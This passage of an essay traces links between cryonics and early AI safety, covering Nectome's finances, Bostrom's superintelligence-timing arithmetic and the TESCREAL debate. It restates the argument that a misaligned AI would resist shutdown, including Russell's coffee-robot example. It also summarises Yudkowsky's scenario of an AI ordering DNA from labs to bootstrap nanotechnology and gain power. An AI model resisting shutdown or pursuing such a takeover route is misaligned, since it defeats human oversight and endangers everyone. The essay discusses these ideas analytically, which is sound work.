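Critch chose the slices himself, so Song could not have shown him only the good ones. But the test used one healthy rat and could not show whether the surgery would go well on a person. Song has separately done the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes. Old people often have diseased arteries, and those who drink the drugs used in Oregon can take an hour or more to die, as less and less oxygen reaches the brain. Nectome's pigs were young and did not die that way.

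### What Harms found

Harms visited the company on 25 March 2026 and published a long and mostly friendly account three weeks later. He liked the staff and thought the method was probably the best available. He also gave a 45% chance that, in at least a quarter of cases, some problem would keep the chemicals from reaching the whole brain.

He was more worried about the business. Nectome was spending $1 million or more a year and had begun the year with about $750,000. A group of Chicago investors had recently withdrawn without explanation. No one on staff had a background in marketing, law or finance. Song expected to preserve thousands of people a year within a few years, but Harms was 94% sure she was wrong.

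Nectome was charging $250,000 for a preservation, or $100,000 for anyone who paid by the end of April. It also sold a $20,000 discount card that took 10% off the price immediately and another 9% each year, so the preservation would be free after ten years. Harms bought two cards but kept his Alcor membership, because Nectome could do nothing for him if he were hit by a car.

A commenter on his essay thought this was the main problem for people who expect superintelligence soon. Most of them are young and healthy, and if they die in the next ten years, it will more likely be from an accident than a slow illness. The commenter recommended traditional cryonics instead. Nectome replied that its preservations are transferable and that most buyers want one for someone they love. This is a fair answer, and it means the service best suits people who expect superintelligence soon and have elderly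 parents.

The same commenter doubted that Nectome would last and criticized it for setting aside only enough money for 100 years of storage. Nectome answered that it would invest 100 times the yearly cost, so it would need to spend only 1% of the fund each year, which the returns should cover indefinitely. Someone else thought that discounts of up to 92% made the company look desperate. A reader who survived cancer had become less interested in living beyond old age and more interested in preventing early deaths, and felt that cancer research was a more realistic way to do that.

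A scientist from Sparks Brain Preservation, another Oregon provider, questioned whether anyone could yet promise a fully traceable human brain, and wrote that no organization had met the foundation's standards. Sparks also uses aldehydes and encourages clients to consider aid in dying. It charges $36,000 to $59,000 and has preserved 21 people. Unlike Nectome, it accepts people who have been dead for days, and it admits it cannot reliably preserve the connections throughout a whole brain.

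A commenter on *Less Dead* had refused to invest in Nectome the previous June because Song's revenue forecasts seemed wildly optimistic. By March, the commenter was inclined to buy a full preservation for $100,000, largely because AI-related investments had made them richer.

When Harms wrote, Nectome had not preserved any paying human client and was still looking for a house for its first centre. Its first commercial sale was the preservation of a dog. Song hoped to pass the Brain Preservation Foundation's new accreditation process and start preserving people before the end of the year. The process requires a company to prove its method on large animals or donated human bodies, then register each client before preservation and publish scans and small tissue samples afterwards. As of early December 2026, there is no known report that Nectome has completed the process or preserved a person.

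### Bostrom's gamble

Bostrom (2026), an Alcor member, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the certainty of death can justify an enormous risk. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", namely ageing. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left to live without superintelligence, which is roughly the world average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live for about 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With p as the chance that it goes badly, building it raises life expectancy when

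(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

or when p is below about 97%.

This follows from the numbers, but the comparison is between superintelligence now and no superintelligence ever. Hardly anyone who wants to slow AI down is asking for it never to be built. If another ten years of safety research would greatly reduce the risk, most people alive today would do better to wait. Bostrom's later models include safety progress and the possibility that people care less about distant years or get less from each extra century. He finds that even high risks are often worth accepting, and that giving more weight to the worst-off people strengthens the case for speed.

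When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he warned that it leaves out important considerations and does not say which timing would be best overall. The largest omission is future generations. Someone who cares about them even a little will find it absurd to accept a 97% risk of ending humanity. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, nevertheless read the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, he groups the paper with one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

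### Could preservation buy time?

In Bostrom's model, everyone who dies before superintelligence arrives is lost. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston challenged this assumption in his August 2026 essay "Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction". According to the Cryonics Society's summary, he argues that society would feel less pressure to gamble on AI for immediate cures if preservation gave dying people hope of reaching future medicine.

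He cites two surveys that he and his colleagues ran. Neuroscientists gave a median chance of 40% that a well-preserved brain would keep its memories. Doctors gave a median chance of 25% that someone preserved in this way could eventually be revived. Both figures are far above the 10% that LessWrong members typically gave, but those members were asked about an average person frozen today, not a brain preserved under good conditions. Doctors also have no special knowledge of what technology will be able to do in a century. The neuroscientists' estimate is more informative, and they were much less confident than Song, who claims that her method keeps everything necessary.

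To add the doctors' estimate to Bostrom's simplest model, suppose that everyone who dies is well preserved and has a 25% chance of waking up to the same 1,400 years. Going without superintelligence then gives an expected 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 72%, which is much lower but still a terrible gamble.

Preservation does more good if the choice is whether to wait another year. About 60 million people die annually, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well, a year's delay costs the average person

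0.75% × 80% = 0.6 percentage points

of their chance of a very long life. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than that. If preservation could bring back a quarter of those who died, the cost would fall to 0.45 points. Waiting becomes cheaper, though not free.

All this assumes that nearly everyone can get preserved. Harms thinks cryonics organizations preserve fewer than 50 people a year worldwide. At that scale, preservation saves too few people to affect the argument, and cryonics has very little time to grow if superintelligence is only a few years away.

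Cryonics could still matter if it reassured people who might otherwise rush AI development. Harms worries about what a powerful person might do if their child had cancer and only a reckless AI project seemed to offer a cure. He hopes that people who dread death would choose preservation instead, since it cannot cause human extinction. But the heads of the AI companies are mostly middle-aged and can expect to live for decades, so fear of death is probably not their main reason to hurry. Money, power and competition also give them reasons to hurry, and cryonics would not remove those.

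The opposite possibility had already come up in Randall's thread. One commenter suggested that cryonics had symbolic value because a society more committed to life might be less willing to let researchers race towards disaster. The reply quoted people Yudkowsky had been answering on Twitter. One wanted to live forever and thought that the chance of curing ageing was small with AI and even smaller without it. Another held that anyone who delayed AI without good reason had "an enormous amount of blood on their hands". Like cryonicists, these people hated death, and they wanted faster AI development for that reason.

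Preservation makes it easier to wait for safer AI, but mainly for people who think it will probably work. Someone who gives it a 5% chance has almost as much reason to hurry as before, and may have signed up because they are unusually determined not to die. Sam Altman, who had reportedly paid Nectome a $10,000 deposit by 2018, went on to lead one of the companies racing to build superintelligence.

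## Did early AI safety share its people and assumptions with cryonics?

By the time Altman paid his deposit to Nectome, AI safety was spreading to universities and large companies. A decade earlier, the field had been so small that one donor or employee could significantly affect it. A few cryonicists in influential positions might therefore have shaped its outlook.

### Staff and donors

PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel funded Yudkowsky's work and signed up for cryonics. The Telegraph reported in 2014 that his contract was with Alcor. Thiel confirmed in a podcast interview that he had signed up (Mollman 2023, *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he’s signed up to be cryogenically preserved*). He called it "an ideological statement" and did not necessarily expect it to work. When the interviewer asked whether he had signed up anyone he loved, he said he wasn't convinced that it works.

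How much Thiel gave, and when, is unconfirmed. He did not end up sharing Yudkowsky's fears. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he told a private audience that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

William Eden worked for both the Singularity Institute and Thiel. Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, profiled him in January 2015, when he was 27. He had been an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In April 2009 he met Hanson and some readers of Overcoming Bias, and he soon started a local group for them. He then moved to San Francisco to work for the institute, where he mostly built the community and taught courses in rationality. Yudkowsky officiated at his wedding. When the institute split into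 MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, Eden left for a health-app company. He later joined Thiel Capital, where he looked for promising research on life extension.

Eden and his wife had wanted cryonics for years but waited to sign up until they earned more. They joined Alcor with their baby daughter in 2013, after he had left the institute, so his case is poor evidence that cryonics led people into AI safety.

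The inventor Ray Kurzweil, Drexler, More and Fahy all spoke at Alcor's conference on life extension in November 2002. Kurzweil and Drexler began discussing how to revive frozen brains there and continued by email, and *Cryonics* printed the exchange. In 2006 Kurzweil, Thiel and Yudkowsky helped to start the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Kurzweil, who has arranged for Alcor to preserve him, also served as a director of the institute. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) describes how two founders of DeepMind, later a leading AI company, used the 2010 summit to meet Thiel. He became an early investor, so the circle helped to fund the building of AI as well as warnings about it.

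Bruce Klein is a more doubtful link, because his later move to the Singularity Institute is unconfirmed. Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation With Bruce J. Klein* (2005) describes him as chair of the Immortality Institute. He was travelling around the United States to interview supporters of longer life, and had filmed more than a hundred hours.

Eric Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002 as a charity to protect humanity from existential risks. According to his biography in the foundation's *Advisory Board*, he has been a cryonicist since 1989 and once served on an Alcor advisory board for investments. But the foundation deals with global catastrophes of every kind, so he is only loosely connected with AI safety.

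Besides Yudkowsky, at least three people had both a cryonics contract and a known connection to the institute: Thiel, Eden and Kurzweil. Their cases are closely linked, since Thiel employed Eden and helped start the summit with Kurzweil. Searching for links also finds the cryonicists and misses the employees who had no interest in cryonics. No known staff list records who had signed up, so the share of the early field with contracts is unknown. Even with the three Oxford researchers who had contracts, the sample is tiny. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for Nectome shows that some funders cared about both AI safety and cryonics as late as 2026.

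### Five assumptions

People can share friends without sharing premises. In its simplest form, the case for worrying about AI has four steps:

1. Machines may become better than people at most tasks that take intelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such machines want what people want.
3. A machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not reach the goal once it was off.
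4. This might happen soon enough to deserve work now.

The table compares this argument with five assumptions that cryonicists commonly make.

| Assumption | Where cryonics uses it | Does the case for AI risk need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minds are patterns | Recovering a person from a stored brain | Only a weaker version |
| Future technology can do whatever physics allows | Repairing or scanning damaged tissue | No, though early versions relied on it |
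| Modest chances of vast outcomes deserve action | Deciding that a contract is worth the price | Sometimes |
| A sound argument can outweigh expert dismissal | Signing up when most scientists are sceptical | Much less than it used to |
| Death is an evil to be defeated | Wanting to be revived | No |

Kurzweil and Drexler's emails show how literally cryonicists could take the idea that a mind is a pattern. Kurzweil thought that revival would require a record of which brain cells connect to which, and also of the chemical levels at each connection. He compared these levels to the weights in an artificial neural network, the numbers that the network adjusts as it learns. A network without its weights can do nothing, and he thought a brain that kept only its wiring would be worse off than a newborn's. He estimated the information in an adult brain as

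10¹¹ cells × 10³ connections each × 10² bytes per connection = 10¹⁶ bytes.

Drexler replied, much as Merkle had argued, that long-term memory might amount to far less, perhaps 10⁹ bytes, so the brain could lose much of the detail without harm. He also argued that the chemical levels depend on stable structures in each connection, so the levels need not survive. Kurzweil largely agreed but wanted somebody to freeze a mouse brain and check.

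Both men treated a brain as stored data, and Kurzweil drew his comparison from his own work on AI. But he was not sure that a perfect copy would be him, and he raised the familiar objection that one stored brain could yield several people.

A person can share this doubt and still fear AI. A machine can be dangerous without being conscious or being a continuation of anybody. The argument that AI is dangerous requires only the weaker claim that intelligence does not depend on something found solely in living brains. Many people who would never accept an upload as their own survival can accept that claim.

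The second assumption, about technology and physics, did pass from one subject to the other. Cryonicists need it because no existing machine can repair a frozen brain. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), Yudkowsky used it to explain how an AI without a body could gain power. The AI would learn to predict how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to labs that make DNA to order, and have someone mix the results. The proteins would build better machines, which would build even better ones. This is essentially the route to assemblers that Drexler described at Lake Tahoe in 1985.

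If assemblers turn out to be impossible, both this scenario and Merkle's repair plan fail. The general case for AI risk would still hold, because a machine could also do great harm by breaking into computers, designing a disease or persuading people to help it. Cryonics also depends on technology accomplishing one extremely difficult job, whereas the case for AI risk requires only that AI surpass people.

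The third assumption is harder to assess. Someone who gives cryonics a 5% chance signs up because the possible gain is so large. But many people who worry about AI do not think the danger is remote. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone means an average of

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million deaths,

and nobody needs to count future generations to find that alarming.

Donors also face small probabilities when they ask what a gift will achieve. A project that lowers the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, but nobody can measure an effect that small, and an optimistic guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Early donors to the Singularity Institute had to weigh small, uncertain probabilities as cryonicists do, even if they thought the danger itself was large.

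Expert opinion on cryonics and AI risk has diverged. Mollman quotes the neuroscientist Clive Coen, who in 2022 called cryonics "a hopeless aspiration that reveals an appalling ignorance of biology". Early warnings about AI were also dismissed. As late as 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Anyone who took the danger seriously in 2005 had to trust an argument over the opinion of most AI researchers, and people who had already trusted an argument over expert opinion on cryonics had some experience of doing that. Since then, several of the most respected AI researchers have issued warnings, so someone can now worry about AI while deferring to experts.

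This change counts in favour of the people who were early, but it does not show that their willingness to overrule specialists is reliable. The same habit can lead to many mistaken beliefs, and people tend to remember the successes.

Hatred of death was plainest at Alcor's 2002 conference, where Robert Freitas, the nanotechnology researcher, said that "natural death is the greatest human catastrophe". Thiel told the Telegraph that people can accept death, deny it or fight it, and that he preferred to fight. But people don't need to hate death to fear AI. Hanson's wife, who accepts that she will die, can still object to a machine killing her and everyone she knows. Hatred of death may even weaken the case for caution, since it gives people a reason to hurry to build an AI that might cure ageing.

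### Three accounts of the connection

*Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) collects a seven-part series by the novelist and journalist Jon Evans. The series traces the rationalists, effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible), cryptocurrency and modern thinking about AI back to the Extropians' mailing list. The first part, *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, starts with the teenage Yudkowsky joining the list in the 1990s, then covers his long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, through which many people discovered the rationalists. In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 7*, Evans (2022) asks whether other dangers from AI might matter more than extinction.

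This account is convincing about particular people. Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Finney all wrote to the list and carried its interests elsewhere. But a history of this kind includes only the influences its author looks for, so it cannot show whether people would have started worrying about AI without the Extropians. There is good evidence that some would have. In 1960, before Ettinger had published his book on cryonics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who build a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

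Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, is harsher in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires and their favourite thinkers believe in salvation through technology, and that this belief flatters them, helps to justify their power and promises an escape from every limit, including death. His chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) opens with Kurzweil's plan to bring back his dead father. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, bills and other papers, which he expects an AI to combine with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father.

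Kurzweil's emails from 2002 contain a strong objection to this plan. Drexler had imagined growing a new brain from a frozen person's DNA and giving it standard skills and memories. Kurzweil called this a "false" reanimation. He wrote that the new person might sincerely thank the doctors and remember signing up, but would be somebody else. By that standard, the man made from the boxes would not be Kurzweil's father, however convincingly he behaved like him.

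Becker's account is therefore persuasive about Kurzweil, who seems to hope for more than his arguments support, but less convincing about people who expect AI to kill them. If they had chosen their beliefs for comfort, they could have found more comforting ones. Fear can still bring rewards, such as a sense of importance, but these are very different from the comfort of believing that a machine will bring back your father.

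The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broadest claim. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon, cosmists want intelligence to spread through space, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres published their full argument, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

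Gebru and Torres want to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any intellectual task. Their answer, as Jaiswal (2025) summarizes it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, begins with eugenics. The first eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave, from the 1990s, hoped to improve people within one generation through genetic engineering and other technology. Gebru and Torres place the whole TESCREAL bundle in this second wave because, they argue, eugenicists first developed transhumanism and the later groups grew out of it.

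*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, identifies four things that the groups share. They have common origins and overlapping members, believe that the future holds either paradise or doom, hold discriminatory attitudes such as a fixation on IQ, and have great influence through rich supporters such as Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. The paper concludes that the people building AGI use talk of safety to avoid responsibility for the harm that their systems already do.

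Cryonics is a small part of this account. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, lists Alcor among the transhumanist organizations. According to Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*, Torres, a former longtermist, noticed Sandberg wearing a metal tag at a two-month workshop in Sweden in 2017, asked him about it, and learned that it was his Alcor tag.

The evidence for overlapping membership is strong, and this history of cryonics adds to it. The link to eugenics is weaker, at least for cryonics. Cryonicists try to preserve people who already exist, while eugenicists care about which people will be born, and Alcor will take anyone who can pay. Some Extropians did want to choose the genes of future children. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich* quotes Max More's prediction that parents would remove deficiencies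 and improve their children's minds and health. He wanted families to decide this, not an authoritarian government. Critics can reasonably call that eugenics too, but it is very different from forced sterilization and has nothing to do with whether an AI will obey its makers.

Jacobin (2025) also reports Torres's claim that many technology leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. Whether that would be a replacement depends partly on the pattern view of identity. People who accept this view may think that uploaded humans have survived, while others will see them as copies of people who died. Cryonicists have argued about this for decades. The disagreement does not arise for a superintelligence that was never a person, which Yudkowsky and Torres could both regard as our replacement.

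Academic research on the culture of AI safety has mostly looked at more recent influences. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), trace the field's basic ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examine how online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions keep its members in touch and reinforce their beliefs. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites their paper and Gebru and Torres's among works that dispute the motives behind claims about AGI and the scientific standing of those claims. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a newcomer in the 2020s could learn the field's culture without meeting any cryonicists.

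### Replies to the TESCREAL thesis

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

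The objection is that Torres wrongly assumes everyone in a conversation believes its premises. Brennan writes that it is not uncommon for effective altruists to accept the arguments about AI without accepting transhumanism. LessWrong's 2014 survey supports this, since belief in cryonics poorly predicted agreement with MIRI's mission, even though the site's founder promoted both.

Brennan also denies that these groups act on tiny probabilities. People who reorganize their lives around AI generally expect it within decades, and philosophers in the movement treat arguments from one-in-a-billion chances as paradoxes to solve. Brennan thinks the dispute with Torres is mostly about facts, because anyone who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, whether or not they accept longtermism.

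This is mostly right, but it sets philosophy aside too quickly. The weight people give to future generations affects how much money they will spend on a given risk, and a community's interests affect which facts its members investigate. Brennan also ends by attributing Torres's criticism to a complete rejection of technological progress. That may apply to some of Torres's own writing, but it does not answer the argument Torres made with Gebru that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, which someone could accept without rejecting technology.

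James Hughes, the transhumanist who polled the movement's members, replied from the left. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) features him and the researcher Eli Sennesh, his co-author on the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. This is fair for transhumanism, since Hughes spent years trying to separate it from libertarian politics. The charge of conspiracy theory is less fair, because Gebru and Torres describe friendships, donations and publications that are mostly public, and shared interests are enough to explain why people fund one another.

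The thesis is also hard to test. Globaia notes that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race as a whole. An engineer who has never heard of the Extropians therefore does not count against it. But if companies with no connection to these groups pursued AGI just as eagerly, for profit or military advantage, that would be evidence that the ideologies were not needed to start the race.

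### Enthusiasts, and critics from elsewhere

Many Extropians were delighted by the prospect of advanced AI, which suggests that the culture around cryonics did not naturally produce fear of it. The ten books that Hibbert and colleagues recommended to beginners included *Mind Children*, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec looks forward to robots as humanity's heirs. Kurzweil predicted in his talk at Alcor's conference that the hardware for human-level AI would exist well before 2030, and that people would then merge with their machines. Max More devised a "Proactionary Principle" to oppose the precautionary principle, which he calls disastrous in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter. Minsky, who wore Alcor's bracelet, was also hopeful about intelligent machines.

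Yudkowsky was once impatient to build superhuman AI. In "Staring into the Singularity", which he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he argued that humanity's one responsibility was to create something smarter than itself, which could deal with any remaining problems. He helped found the Singularity Institute to build such a mind. He later explained on Overcoming Bias that he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what was right and do it.

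Yudkowsky became afraid of AI when he realized that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a worthless goal. Bostrom later named this idea the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like two axes at right angles. None of the five assumptions implies it. Yudkowsky thought minds were physical, trusted future technology and hated death both before and after this change. Those beliefs help explain why he was thinking about superintelligence in the 1990s, when few others were, but they cannot explain why he decided it was dangerous.

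Gebru and Torres think these enthusiasts fit the pattern. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* argues that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins, and Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while. This works well as a claim about who started the conversation, but shared origins can't show which side is right.

Three leading computer scientists developed similar fears without relying on cryonics. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off, even though it does not fear death. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them. His argument does not depend on any view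 about uploading or the value of a long life.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, published "How Rogue AIs may Arise" in May 2023. His first premise is that brains are biological machines, which he regards as the scientific consensus. He then argues that a computer able to learn as well as a person would soon do better, because computers have larger memories and can exchange information much faster. His first premise is the weaker version of the pattern view, which leaves open whether a particular person could survive in a computer.

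Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with Bengio, left Google the same month so that he could speak freely about the dangers. In a 2022 paper, "The Forward-Forward Algorithm", he had described what he called mortal computation, in which knowledge dies with the hardware that learned it. A brain works this way because the strengths of its connections suit its own cells and would be useless in another brain. Ordinary computers do not have this limitation, since many identical machines can run the same network, pool what they learn and replace any machine that breaks. Hinton came to fear digital systems partly for this reason. He has not shown that uploading is impossible, since a simulation could in principle copy the cells as well as the connections, but his fear starts from a difference between brains and computers that cryonicists hope to overcome. He also does not share their attitude to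 death, and joked at a conference in 2023 that immortality would be a very bad idea for old white men.

These three men had some connection to the earlier group. Russell discusses Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his book, and by 2023 anyone who worked on AI had probably heard the basic argument. Their example shows that a person can accept the case for AI risk without accepting the case for cryonics, but it leaves open how soon the profession would have considered the danger if the Extropians and their successors had never raised it.

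### What an idea's origin can and cannot show

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Drexler's talk at Lake Tahoe illustrates why this is a mistake. He was right that scientists would learn to design proteins, but nobody has built the assemblers he expected to follow. He made both forecasts in the same talk, so the audience could not have used their origin to decide which to believe.

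Critics of the TESCREAL thesis can make the same mistake. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about utopia and apocalypse to Christian theological debates of the early and mid-20th century. Even if the post is right, the origin of their language has no bearing on whether AI companies are harming people.

Origins do matter when people's agreement serves as evidence. Suppose that a sensible person is twice as likely to give a warning if a danger is real as if it is not. Ten people who form their opinions separately and all give the warning then multiply the odds that the danger is real by

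2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If one person's warning doubles the odds that a danger is real, and nine others copy it, the ten warnings together still only double the odds. The agreement among Yudkowsky, his employees and his readers in 2010 was closer to copying than to independent judgment. Hinton and Bengio's warnings add more because both men had spent their careers on neural networks and had professional reasons to hope that the danger was not real.

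A group's origins can also suggest what it has missed. The early writers on AI risk learned from Drexler to think about machines that copy and improve themselves, and Yudkowsky's "seed AI" was a program that would rewrite its own code. Companies instead built powerful AI by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, which took a lot of electricity and many low-paid workers to label data. Gebru and Torres emphasize the harm to those workers, to users and to the environment. People who picture one brilliant program in a laboratory could easily overlook these harms. Someone who accepts this criticism can still believe that AI might kill everyone.

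A second possible blind spot is what other people want. In Bostrom's simplest model, the reward for taking an enormous risk is a life of about 1,400 years. Someone who pays Alcor every year in the hope of such a life may find that gamble easier to understand than most people would. Gillett and colleagues found that only a minority of the Americans they surveyed were interested in cryonics. Some of the others presumably doubted that it would work but would still like to live for centuries, so the survey does not show what they would risk. To find out, researchers could ask a representative sample what chance of human extinction they would accept for a thousand more years of life.
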